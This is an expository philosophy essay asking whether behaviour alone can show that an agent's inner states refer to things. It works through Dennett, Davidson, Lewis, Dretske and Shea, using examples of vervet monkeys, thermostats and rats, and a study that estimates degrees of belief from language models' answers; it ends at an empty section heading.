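# Can Behaviour Show That an Agent's Inner States Refer to Things?

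## What it is for an inner state to refer, and what behaviour is asked to show

An inner state refers when it is about something, such as an object, a kind of thing or a property, often one well outside the creature or machine that has the state. People appeal to such states when they explain behaviour, for example by saying that a driver braked because she saw a cyclist, or that a dog is waiting at the door because it expects its owner. Cognitive scientists do the same when they posit mental representations. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines these as parts of a cognitive system that stand for other things. Observers can see behaviour, but they can't directly see that a state stands for something, and philosophers disagree about whether behaviour alone could ever settle what a state is about, or whether it is about anything.

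Vervet monkeys are the standard example. According to the summary in *Preliminary evidence for one-trial social learning of vervet monkey alarm calling*, adults of the Kenyan subspecies give distinct alarm calls for threats from the air, predators on the ground and snakes, and monkeys that hear the ground-predator call climb trees. Suppose a monkey feeding on the ground hears that call and runs up the nearest tree, and an observer says that something in the monkey now stands for a leopard. The observer might mean only that we can predict what the monkey will do by treating it this way. They might mean that this account explains the monkey's behaviour better than any rival does. Or they might mean literally that the monkey has an inner state that stands for a leopard.

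In ordinary life people assert all of this at once, but each claim can be true while the next is false. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a deliberately silly example of prediction without explanation. In *True Believers* (1981), he invites his audience to treat the lectern in the lecture room as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the prediction is worthless because everyone already knew that it would, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire to fit.

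The monkey's behaviour, like the lectern's, might be explained without inner states that refer to anything. The monkey may climb whenever it hears a sound with a certain acoustic shape. Supposing that it thinks about leopards would still predict the climbing, but a rule linking sound to movement would predict it just as well and assume less. *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) describes evidence that would favour attributing a thought. It imagines an animal that cries out whenever a black patch fills at least one per cent of a clear sky. Suppose researchers then find that dozens of other sights, sounds and smells produce the same cry, that these have no sensory feature in common, and that each is evidence of a predator nearby. The single thought "there is a predator nearby" would then explain cries that would otherwise need dozens of separate rules. The equivalent test for the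 monkey is whether it also takes refuge when it smells a leopard or sees a spotted flank in the grass.

If the monkey passes, the leopard account explains its behaviour better than the known rivals do, but it could still be false, because there may be a better rival that nobody has thought of. The monkey's state might be about danger on the ground, or about large cats in general, with "leopard" merely the observer's nearest word. Researchers can also use the explanation without claiming anything about what goes on inside the monkey. Dennett, in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), recommended the vocabulary of belief and desire to people who study vervets as an interim method that would not commit them too early to particular models of how the animals process information.

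An inner state can also refer to something when an observer's predictions of the animal's behaviour fail. A vervet too lame to climb might hear the call and be in the same state as its companions, but an observer who did not know about its leg would predict its movements wrongly.

### Two ways for behaviour to be enough

The claim that behaviour is enough to show reference can mean two things. It can mean that behaviour is evidentially sufficient, which is to say that it is strong enough evidence to justify believing that the state refers, though the belief could be false. A rash can justify a diagnosis of measles in this way, even though some patients with the same rash have something else. The claim can also mean that behaviour is constitutively sufficient, which is to say that referring consists only in behaving in the right way, so the behaviour guarantees it. For example, someone who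 regularly swims ten lengths of a pool can swim, whatever an examination of her muscles shows.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined a man called Karl, whose beliefs, desires and meanings have to be recovered from the physical facts about him. Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?", which is a different question from how anyone could find out what Karl believes.

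Dennett's answer is openly constitutive. Being a system whose behaviour an observer can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs and desires is, he writes, "all there is to being a true believer". Whether this strategy would succeed is an objective matter, even if no observer tries it. Bennett's position is less clear. In the 1991 paper he treats the unity of an animal's behaviour as evidence about how things are for the animal. But Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, holds that an animal's relations to its surroundings bear on what it believes, "not merely to our evidence" about it. He also agrees with Dennett that if no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes, there is no correct answer beyond our reach. A person who thinks of behaviour only as evidence has no reason to accept that, just as a doctor with two equally good diagnoses has no reason to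 conclude that there is no fact about which disease the patient has.

Byrne (1998), in *Interpretivism*, finds in Dennett and Davidson the thesis that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief. Byrne points out that an "if and only if" gives no reason to treat either side as more basic. The interpreter's verdicts could therefore be guaranteed to match the person's beliefs without being what believing consists in. Such a guarantee is weaker than constitution, which entails it.

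Much of the dispute about behaviour and reference depends on whether behaviour is supposed to be constitutively or evidentially sufficient for reference, because different things count against each claim. A single possible agent that behaves in all the right ways, but whose states refer to nothing, would refute constitutive sufficiency. It would not count against evidential sufficiency if such agents are rare or far-fetched. Conversely, a well-designed experiment on monkeys may make it very likely that their states are about leopards without giving any support to the idea that reference consists in behaviour.

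### Content, vehicle and information

A state's content is what the state is about, and its vehicle is the physical thing that has the content. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Frances Egan defines a vehicle as a physically realised state or structure. To say that it has content is to say that there is a condition under which it represents accurately. In the monkey, the vehicle would be some pattern of neural activity, which a physiologist could describe completely without mentioning leopards. The content would be that a leopard is near. Egan adds that a representation has all its effects through its vehicle, which is one reason content is hard to find by looking inside the animal. The firing of the cells moves the monkey's legs whether or not anyone describes the firing as about a leopard.

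An ascription is an observer's statement that a state has a certain content, and it can be careless or wrong. Even people who tie having a mind closely to interpretation accept this. In *Belief*, Mölder argues that having a mental state consists in its being properly ascribable to someone, but he denies that merely ascribing it is enough, since a person can do that on a whim.

Reference is also more than carrying information. On the usual definition, a state A carries information about a condition B when A makes B more probable, that is, when P(B | A) > P(B). Martínez calls this "indication". Suppose a leopard is near the troop in 1 per cent of all hours, but in 20 per cent of the hours in which the monkey's state occurs. The state then carries information about leopards, even though there is no leopard nearby in 80 per cent of the hours in which it occurs.

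That relation is too easily satisfied to be reference. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by P(A) gives P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), which treats A and B alike. So if the monkey's state carries information about the leopard, the leopard's presence carries information about the monkey's state. Yet the leopard does not stand for anything in the monkey, and Martínez lists this asymmetry among the constraints that theories of representation should respect. The state also carries information about much besides leopards, including the sound at the monkey's ear, the caller's fright and even a quarrel in the troop, since vervets give similar-sounding calls during aggression (Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, 2015, *Vervets revisited*). Finally, information doesn't need a user. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree uses that information.

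Most importantly, a correlation cannot be mistaken. No leopard is there on four out of five occasions when the state occurs, but those occasions are already counted in the 20 per cent correlation. If the state is about a leopard, however, it misrepresents on those occasions, because it presents a leopard as being there when there is none.

### A thermostat in a draught

In a simple thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the air around it cools, until it closes a switch and the boiler fires. The strip's position varies with the temperature and causes a response that suits the temperature. If the thermostat hangs in a cold draught in a warm room, the boiler fires and the room overheats. The person who hung it there made a mistake, but the strip may not have misrepresented anything. One could say that it wrongly represented the room as cold, or equally that it correctly represented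 the air touching it as cold. The device moves the same way in either case, and nothing else it does favours one description over the other.

Dennett makes a similar point by changing what a thermostat is connected to. With other inputs and outputs, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He is willing to say that the thermostat has a belief, of a very poor sort, about a particular boiler because someone attached it to that boiler. He then imagines adding an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear for complaints, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel. As these links multiply, the device would suit fewer other jobs, and its states become more definitely about heat and this room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" in the transition from the simple thermostat to a system that really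 has an internal representation of the world.

Bennett thinks this is too generous to the simplest systems. He allows talk of belief and desire only where it meets his "unity condition", which requires it to group together episodes that nothing simpler groups together. The thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does. Bennett grants that this is a matter of degree, but says some things do not qualify at all.

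Bennett also gives the clearest account of why error matters. If a creature could be neither mistaken nor ignorant, "it believes that there is a fly" would mean no more than "there is a fly". His example is an animal that snaps up flies and occasionally a fly-sized piece of bark that the wind blows past. The animal may always think that it is getting a fly, and sometimes be wrong, or it may always think, correctly, that it is getting something small and dark, or "a fly or a piece of bark". Bennett proposes looking at the animal's other dealings with flies and bark. If it hunts flies in several ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it wants flies and that it made a mistake when it swallowed the bark.

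The thermostat in the draught doesn't interact with rooms in any other way that could play this part, but Dennett's enriched version does. If the enriched thermostat responds to the room's warmth in many ways, and then fires the boiler because of a draught, it is much more natural to say that it was wrong about the room.

### What counts as behaviour

Bennett's treatment of the fly-catcher is typical in relying on a whole range of conduct. A single response shows very little. As Bennett (1990) writes in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, "one-shot deals are uninterpretable". Behavioural evidence therefore includes the agent's dispositions, or what it would do in circumstances that have not arisen, as well as what it has done. It also includes the agent's surroundings, since "it ran towards the river" describes more than the movement of its legs.

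Even a long record of behaviour leaves room for different interpretations, because what an animal does depends on both what it believes and what it wants. An interpreter with enough freedom to adjust the desires can make almost any belief fit. Bennett illustrates the danger with the suggestion that an animal screamed because it wanted to eat an eagle and thought the scream would kill it. He finds two limits on the interpreter's freedom. The beliefs must fit what the animal's senses could have picked up, and basic desires stay fairly constant, apart from changes with a visible cause such as a large meal.

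Speech is behaviour too, but Bennett sets it aside in his work on animals, on the ground that we can recognise a noise as meaningful speech only if we can find out something about the speaker's thoughts independently. Dennett worries that words can make thoughts look more definite than they are. He argues that ordinary conversation presses people to give their beliefs and wants a precision they did not have before anyone asked, much as a waiter would by asking "How many?" when a customer orders baked beans.

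Responses in experiments also belong on the list. Bennett prefers to observe animals undisturbed when that can answer the question, but he conjectures that definitive answers will always require experiments, because rival accounts often differ only about situations that rarely arise in the wild.

Behaviour here excludes the agent's wiring, its neural or computational states, and the evolution or training that produced them. An animal's past conduct counts as behavioural evidence, but the fact that natural selection preserved its ancestors because they caught flies does not. The distinction matters because different inner processes can yield the same responses to the same inputs, a point that *Grounding Mental Representations in a Virtual Multi-Level Functional Framework* recalls from the debate over behaviourism, and because some philosophers hold that those processes, or their history, are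 what make a state refer. Behaviour is roughly what Byrne's ideal interpreter observes. She watches film of her subject shot from every angle and misses nothing, even blinking and reddening ears, but on Dennett's and Davidson's view she does not need to look inside the head.

### Four positions

Interpretationists hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation of its behaviour gives it. Realists about content, such as Shea in *Naturalising Representational Content*, look for what makes an inner state a representation and gives it its content. Realists who defend teleosemantics find this in what the state, or the system that uses it, was selected or trained to do. Deflationists, such as Egan, regard content as part of how we describe and explain a mechanism and deny that it is a further fact about the mechanism. A fourth position, which descends from the philosopher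 W. V. Quine, is that behaviour never settles reference, because several assignments of objects to an agent's signs fit all the evidence and nothing makes one of them uniquely right. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out this position.

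## The view that being well interpreted is enough

Interpretationism, as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define it, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote this definition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* before describing their experiment on the view. What the system is made of and how it came to exist make no difference, and the definition doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be.

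One argument for the view starts from how people learn to understand each other. A child learns what her parents mean from what they say and do in circumstances that she can also observe. She could not learn a fact about meaning that made no difference to anything an observer could notice. The philosopher Donald Davidson concluded that what a fully informed interpreter could find out about a speaker's meanings and beliefs "is all there is to learn". *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes this remark as a statement of interpretationism.

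David Lewis had a different argument. He thought that "belief", "desire" and "meaning" are terms of a common-sense theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how people's attitudes relate to what they perceive and do. Those platitudes define the terms, so anything that more or less fits them counts as a person's beliefs, desires and meanings. Similarly, if two chess players move a bottle top according to the rules for a bishop, the bottle top is the bishop, and nobody needs to examine it to check.

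### Solving for Karl

Davidson described the method in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), where an interpreter meets speakers of an unknown language and has no dictionary. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he adds that the interpreter's evidence can't include detailed information about the speakers' beliefs and intentions, because nobody could have that before understanding what they say. The interpreter can, however, find out which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that holding a sentence true is already an attitude to something with a meaning. But an observer can recognise this attitude without knowing what the sentence means.

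Suppose that Karl, the man in Lewis's thought experiment, shouts Lewis's word "Ionlay!" when a large yellow dog comes out of the grass. If the word means that a lion is present, Karl is mistaken about the dog, but if it means that a large animal is present, he is right. His shout depends on both what he means and what he believes, so we can't infer either from the shout alone.

Davidson's answer is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that Karl's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, then works out what his sentences would have to mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence, which concerns how the speaker's beliefs fit together, and correspondence, which concerns how they fit the world. Suppose Karl has shouted "Ionlay!" at forty lions and at one dog in poor light. If the word means "lion", he was right forty times and made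 one understandable mistake. If it means "large animal", he was right all forty-one times, but he is wrong every time he looks at a buffalo and shakes his head at "Ionlay".

Lewis suggests that a charitable interpreter should look for a shared method of learning from experience, one that would lead us from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and Karl from his evidence to roughly his. Charity doesn't require the interpreter to give Karl the interpreter's own opinions, since Karl may have had different evidence. Karl's desires and ours should likewise rest on shared basic values. Even this holds only approximately, because upbringing changes people, for example by teaching some of them to like raw eel.

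Lewis reconstructs Davidson's procedure as a loop:

1. The interpreter uses charity to give Karl a provisional set of beliefs and desires.
2. Leaving aside occasions when Karl would have a reason to lie, the interpreter notes which sentences he accepts.
3. The interpreter adjusts Karl's beliefs and the meanings of his sentences together. Karl should come out mostly right, and a finite and fairly simple set of rules should generate the meanings.
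4. Given those beliefs, the interpreter works out from Karl's conduct what he wants.
5. If the new beliefs and desires change the verdict on when Karl had a reason to lie, the interpreter goes back to the second step.

The fourth step treats Karl as rational. Lewis uses decision theory to say what this means. Karl's action should have the highest expected value of all those open to him, given his own beliefs and desires. Suppose he assigns a value of −1 to the effort of climbing a tree and −20 to meeting a lion on the ground, and gives a lion's presence probability p. Climbing is the better choice when 20p > 1, or p > 0.05. Someone who sees Karl climb and knows these values learns only that p is above 0.05. Someone who doesn't know the values learns even less, because a man who is almost sure of a lion but not much afraid of it may do the same as a terrified man who thinks a lion is unlikely.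 To separate belief from desire, the interpreter needs many choices with different stakes.

Lewis thought that Davidson's procedure relied too heavily on speech, and he preferred the reverse order. His interpreter first works out the beliefs and desires of Karl, the person being interpreted, from everything Karl does and the evidence he has received over his life, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour. The interpreter then works out what Karl's sentences mean. Only Lewis's order can be applied to a creature without sentences, because Davidson's starts from the sentences a creature holds true.

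The two philosophers also start from different facts. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson allows his interpreter only the facts about behaviour, whereas Lewis starts from all the physical facts about Karl, including those about his brain. Someone who follows Lewis can therefore be an interpretationist and still deny that behaviour is enough. If a machine looked up Karl's every response in a giant table, Davidson would have to interpret it the same way as Karl, but Lewis would not have to. Chalmers puts Daniel Dennett on Davidson's side and observes that behaviourist programmes of this kind have gradually lost ground to ones like Lewis's.

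Lewis's 1974 principles use the physical facts mainly to establish what Karl does and what evidence he has had, and make little use of facts about his brain. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) moves further from the individual's behaviour. Lewis's example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In one defective unit, that state no longer has its usual effects. Nothing about this unit alone gives a reason to interpret the state as storing the number, but Lewis says that it does store it, because that is what the state does in 58Cs generally. Similarly, Karl may believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of this belief in other people, even if nothing he does suggests it.

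This correctly allows that a vervet too lame to climb can have the same thought about a leopard as the rest of its troop. But an observer then needs to know that the lame monkey is in the same state as the others, and its behaviour may not show that.

### Why reference comes last

So far the interpreter has dealt only with whole beliefs and sentences. Davidson explains why in *Reality Without Reference* (1977). People use sentences to get things done, and words refer only as parts of sentences, so behaviour is more direct evidence of which sentences are true than of what words refer to. An observer can see Karl accept a sentence when a lion is there, but can't see him refer to the lion. This is a problem because it seems that we must explain what words refer to before we can explain what makes sentences true. Davidson's solution is to give up reference as a basic notion and keep it only as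 a "theoretical construct" that a theory of truth uses to state the conditions under which sentences are true.

Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, shows how such a construct earns its place, using a toy language whose sentences include "Asa runs". The interpreter adopts two rules:

- "Asa" refers to Asa.
- For any name N, "N runs" is true if and only if the thing that N refers to runs.

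It follows that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs. Only this last statement can be checked directly against the evidence. Speakers accept the sentence when Asa runs and not when Beth does, so the interpreter can reject a theory on which "Asa" refers to Beth and "runs" has its usual meaning.

If a language had only one name and one verb, the interpreter could write down when "Asa runs" is true without saying what "Asa" refers to. But ten names and ten verbs make a hundred simple sentences, which the interpreter can cover with twenty rules about words instead of a hundred separate entries. The rules also match speakers' abilities, since someone who forgets who "Asa" is stops understanding ten sentences at once, and someone who learns a new name can understand ten more. Once the language contains "something runs", a list of sentences about named individuals can't be enough even in principle,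 because the thing that runs may have no name.

The same reasoning applies to states inside an animal. If a monkey has one state that occurs when a leopard seems to be near, an interpreter can say when that state is correct without dividing it into a part for leopards and a part for nearness. The division becomes useful for explaining the monkey's behaviour if the monkey also acts as though a leopard has left, is asleep or is up the tree, and does the same with eagles. Interpretationism therefore ties reference to how freely an agent recombines parts of its thoughts, and a very simple agent could have states that are right or wrong even if no part of them refers to anything.

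Reference on this account could be real, or it could be only a device for calculating which sentences are true. Williams separates two standards for when an interpreter may use a theory of what someone's words refer to. The first requires only that the theory fit the evidence, while the second requires that the words really do refer to the things the theory assigns to them. The first standard lets an interpreter use two incompatible theories, much as two incompatible stories can both help a child to sleep. Williams suggests that Davidson might have done best to settle for the first standard and insist that "semantics does not have to be true to be good".

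Something can begin as a theoretical construct and still be real. Biologists posited genes to explain patterns of inheritance long before anyone knew what genes were made of, and later found something in the cell that produced those patterns. In the case of reference, though, Davidson accepts that several different relations between words and objects would serve a theory of truth equally well. If nothing favours one of these relations over the others, it's hard to see what could make any one of them the real relation of reference.

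Lewis at first appealed to simplicity to favour one interpretation over others that fit the behaviour equally well. According to Williams, he conceded that facts about reference would then be "no more objective" than our standards of what is simple. Later he measured simplicity in a language whose basic predicates stand for the world's fundamental properties. That removes the dependence on human taste, but only for people who believe that the world has such a privileged set of properties. It also means that fit with behaviour doesn't settle reference by itself, so an interpretationist who wants one real relation of reference has to add a constraint of this sort.

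Kirk Ludwig and Ernest Lepore object to treating belief and meaning as purely theoretical notions. People apply these notions to themselves without studying their own behaviour, and Karl doesn't need to watch himself shout to know that he meant a lion. If our grasp of the notions goes beyond their use in interpreting others, there is a real question which of two equally good interpretations is correct. This counts against the claim that having a belief is only a matter of being well interpreted. But Karl's report "I meant a lion" is another sentence, which a rival interpreter can reinterpret along with the rest. The objection succeeds only if Karl's knowledge of his own meaning is more than a readiness to say such things.

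### Thermostats and patterns

On Goldstein and Lederman's formulation, a thermostat seems to have beliefs. Suppose it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is at 18. A rational agent with that desire and belief, and control of a boiler, would turn the boiler on, and the thermostat does.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the same problem for thermometers, using a distinction from the philosopher William Child. According to pure interpretationism, being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them. According to supplemented interpretationism, it is enough only if some further condition holds. Child also distinguishes constitutive from non-constitutive interpretationism, and either kind can be pure or supplemented. Goldstein and Lederman's sentence states a pure view, but its "if and only if" does not make that view constitutive, for the reason Byrne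 gave.

According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett replies by adding a condition. Interpreting a system as a believer counts only if this explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. The thermostat fails this condition for the same reason it failed Bennett's. The bending strip also explains what happens when the metal rusts, which the supposed beliefs do not. This reply is stricter than Dennett's own remark that a thermostat has a belief of a very poor sort. Chalmers takes a position between these two, holding that a thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense but plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as a goal.

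The software agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe are harder to dismiss. They live in a simulated town, and each consists of a language model together with written records of what the agent has observed and plans to do. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them all and asked what activities they would like. Attributing that goal to the agent lets an observer explain how the party gradually came about and why the agent held conversations that would otherwise seem unrelated.

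Dennett's condition raises the question of whom the explanation has to be better for. A being that could calculate the path of every particle would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people to predict what they do. In "True Believers", Dennett imagines Martians with this ability. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts at once that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by an immense calculation. Dennett argues that the Martian has missed something objective, since the husband could bring about the same result in a huge number of physically different ways, and only the human can see what they have in common.

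In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett makes this more exact by holding that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every element. Such a description can exist even if nobody needs it, so the Martian's talents are irrelevant. This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs exist only in the interpreter's mind. But the same behaviour may have several short descriptions, so the answer doesn't establish a single correct interpretation. Dennett accepts this, and says that two interpreters could attribute substantially different beliefs to one person with no deeper fact to settle which attribution is right.

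### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder made the interpretationist's condition measurable by asking whether a single number, understood as a degree of belief, could predict a language model's answers to many different questions about the same case. This resembles Bennett's test for animals, in which one thought has to replace dozens of separate rules.

They used nine language models and 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, with details such as age, blood pressure and diabetes, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, the cases came from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and the unknown fact was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read about a social science experiment and had to judge which of two conditions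 would produce the higher average result.

For each case the researchers collected 16 outputs: one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 came in matched sets of three. In the three prompts of one set, for example, the researchers told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent, offered it a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 if not, and told it that missing a sick patient was 4 times as bad as screening a healthy one. An agent that maximises expected value should switch to yes on all three at the same probability, which is 1/(r + 1) when the ratio of the stakes is r to 1. The stakes in the prompts play the role of Karl's desires, so the experiment tests whether an observer can recover beliefs when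 the desires are given.

The researchers then supposed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, and that z affects each decision according to the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case, while z changes from case to case and stays the same for every question. The probability of a yes passes one half when logit(z) = −α/β. If that happens at z = 0.2 and β is 2, the model says yes about 16 per cent of the time when z is 0.1 and about 88 per cent of the time when z is 0.4. A larger β makes the switch sharper. To fix the scale, the researchers assumed that the probability the model states will on average equal z.

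The formula is deliberately rigid in that a higher z can only make a yes more likely. Smolin and Wilder warn that if the relation between z and the answers could take any shape, one number could encode any behaviour. For example, 13 arbitrary decisions can be written as a string of ones and zeros with a decimal point in front. The resulting number contains all 13, but calling it a belief would explain as little as saying that a lectern wants to stay put. The researchers also checked whether the formula was too strict by allowing first two hidden numbers and then a more flexible curve. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

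They estimated α and β from one set of cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the probability and the two ratings and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability and the ratings. Arbitrary behaviour would fail this test, because some of the answers would not help predict the others.

The strong models passed, with concordance scores between 0.8 and 0.95. This score is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, and guessing would give 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the strong models' outputs. Weak models did much worse. For the most capable models, predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two kinds of prompt, or two domains, and tested it on the remaining one. In the best models, the stated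 probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

Weak models also gave different answers to equivalent questions. Many needed a higher z to say yes to a bet than to the same decision worded differently, though this effect mostly disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder still think weaker models can have something like degrees of belief, because the models' answers vary with z, though not as instructed in the prompts.

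The researchers also examined whose belief z might be. For 30 cases in each domain, they had two of the models reason about the case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model therefore has no single degree of belief about a case independent of what it has just written.

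Smolin and Wilder leave open whether interpretationism is true, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They tested whether some models meet the interpretationist's condition. Strong models meet it, at least for one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts. Higher scores would not show whether meeting the condition is enough for belief.

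The results also don't show what z is about. z predicts choices about kidney disease, but that doesn't by itself show that it is about kidney disease. Every question in that domain concerned the same disease, and all 16 questions about a patient came with the same profile. If z measured how old and unwell the patient sounded, it could rise and fall in the same way and predict the same choices by the same formula. The success across domains suggests that the models treat z as a degree of confidence, whatever the question is. This supports the claim that z works like a belief, but it doesn't show what the belief is about.

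More behavioural evidence could narrow down what z is about. Researchers could ask the models about a frail eighty-year-old with healthy kidneys and a fit thirty-year-old with an inherited kidney disease. In a second test, they could keep the same profiles but ask about heart disease. If the answers depended on kidney health rather than age or fitness in the first test, and changed with the disease in the second, an interpretationist would have good reason to say that z is about kidney disease. A realist about content would still want to know which state of the network carries z, and whether that state has the right connection to kidneys. Smolin and Wilder inferred z entirely from the models' answers and did not look for it inside the models.

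## The view that reference depends on inner states and their history

Realists about content hold that an inner state refers because of facts about the state itself, such as what produces it, what it correlates with in the world, how the system uses it and what shaped that use. On this view, behaviour can be very good evidence of these facts, but it does not make the state refer.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, distinguishes what gives a state its content from how anyone can tell what that content is. He reserves "realism" for accounts on which contents have real vehicles, whose interactions explain what the system does. Vehicles matter to him because different processes can produce the same behaviour. A machine that multiplies any two whole numbers from 1 to 99 could look up each answer in a table of 9,801 entries, or it could multiply in columns and carry digits.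 Both methods give the same answers, but only the machine that works in columns has a state that stands for the digit carried.

Mistakes can help us tell these machines apart. If the carrying step breaks, the machine gets 27 × 8 and 46 × 3 wrong but still gets 21 × 4 right, whereas a damaged entry in a table spoils only one product. Shea argues that if vehicles are real, we should expect such patterns, because an error at one step spreads to the steps that depend on it and leaves earlier steps alone. Views that ascribe content to a whole agent, without vehicles, give no reason to expect them. The pattern of mistakes makes it likely that the machine carries digits but doesn't guarantee it, because an engineer could fill a table with exactly the answers that the broken machine gives.

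### Causes, correlations and mistakes

The simplest realist theory is that a state is about whatever causes it, or whatever it carries information about. Such theories have trouble explaining how a state can be mistaken. *Situated Neural Representations* gives the example of a horse that someone mistakes for a cow in poor visibility. If the cause fixed the content, the resulting state would be about a horse and therefore correct. These theories also leave unclear why the state is about the animal and not about the light reaching the eye, which is a more immediate cause.

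Jerry Fodor made this famous as the "disjunction problem". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, both dogs and blows to the head can cause the thought "dog", and a causal theory has to explain why the thought isn't about dogs-or-blows-to-the-head. Fodor's 1987 solution was that some causes depend on others. Horses in fog cause the thought "cow" only because cows do. If cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too, but cows would still cause it even if nobody confused the two animals. An observer can find out that someone confuses horses with cows in fog, but it is much harder to find out what would happen if cows no longer made people think of cows.

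### A rat and a tone

Fred Dretske looked instead at what learning does with a correlation. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain his account using a rat that learns to press a lever when a light comes on. With a tone in place of the light, it goes as follows:

1. The tone produces an inner state, C, in the rat. At first, C does not make the rat press the lever.
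2. The experimenter arranges for the lever to deliver food only while the tone is sounding. The rat sometimes presses the lever by chance, and gets food if the tone is on.
3. Because C goes along with the tone, C gradually comes to cause the movements of pressing.
4. C thereby acquires the function of indicating the tone, and so represents it.

In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited C. When the trained rat hears the tone and presses the lever, the tone is the triggering cause, because it set off C, which moved the paw. But this doesn't explain why C leads to pressing rather than scratching. The structuring cause explains that. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines it as an event that causes a triggering cause to produce its effect. Here it lies in the training, when C occurred with the tone and pressing during the tone brought food. Lockery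 and Stich's other example is a thermostat that a man has connected to his garage door. Warm weather triggers the door to open, but the structuring cause is whatever led him to connect them, such as a wish to let the dog out on hot days.

Recruitment allows a state to misrepresent. Suppose C occurs 42 times during training, 40 times with the tone and twice when a hinge squeaks at a similar pitch. Pressing the lever at a squeak brings no food, so only C's correlation with the tone helps to explain why C came to cause pressing. C is therefore about the tone, and it misrepresents if a squeak sets it off a week later. If a state were instead about whatever it correlated with most strongly, C would be about tones-or-squeaks and would be right every time, since P(tone or squeak | C) = 1, while P(tone | C) = 40/42, or about 0.95.

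Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske can't easily allow this room for error and also give C a definite content. In Dretske's early work, C indicates the tone only if P(tone | C) = 1, so two squeaks would disqualify it. C could then be wrong only after training, in new surroundings, and real learning rarely involves such a perfect correlation. If a weaker correlation is enough, C also indicated any high-pitched sound and that pressing would bring food. Each of these correlations could help explain what the rat learned.

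Buckner proposes that a state is about whatever the animal would come to track better as it learned from its failed predictions. An observer can look for signs of this learning. For example, a rat that stops pressing when it hears squeaks seems to be getting better at tracking something else. But Buckner requires that the rat itself detect its mistake. The rat may have done so, or its habit may have weakened because it brought no food, and the rat's behaviour could look the same in both cases.

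Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, criticizes Dretske's larger attempt to show that what a belief is about helps explain what the believer does. One difficulty is that a belief's effects depend on the believer's other beliefs and desires, so a trained rat that has just eaten may ignore the tone. Learning therefore can't give beliefs their content by tying each of them to a particular movement. Ludwig also points out that C has the function of indicating the tone only once it causes pressing, so that function can't explain why C came to cause pressing. C came to do so because it was correlated with the tone during training, when it did not yet represent anything.

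Ludwig's point about timing is good, but it doesn't show that history fails to fix what C is about. A banknote is genuine because of where it was printed, even though a vending machine responds only to its paper and ink. Some critics reject the appeal to history altogether, often citing the imagined case of Swampman, who duplicates a person but has no past.

Someone who filmed the training would see the rat gradually come to press the lever mostly when the tone sounded. A later observer could test whether food had shaped this habit by making the lever deliver food only in silence. If the rat soon changed its habit, that would be good evidence that food had shaped the old one too. But neither observer could see which inner state learning had recruited. Lockery and Stich remark that a rat probably has many states that indicate that a light is on, and the same must be true of a tone.

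### What the user needs and what the detector responds to

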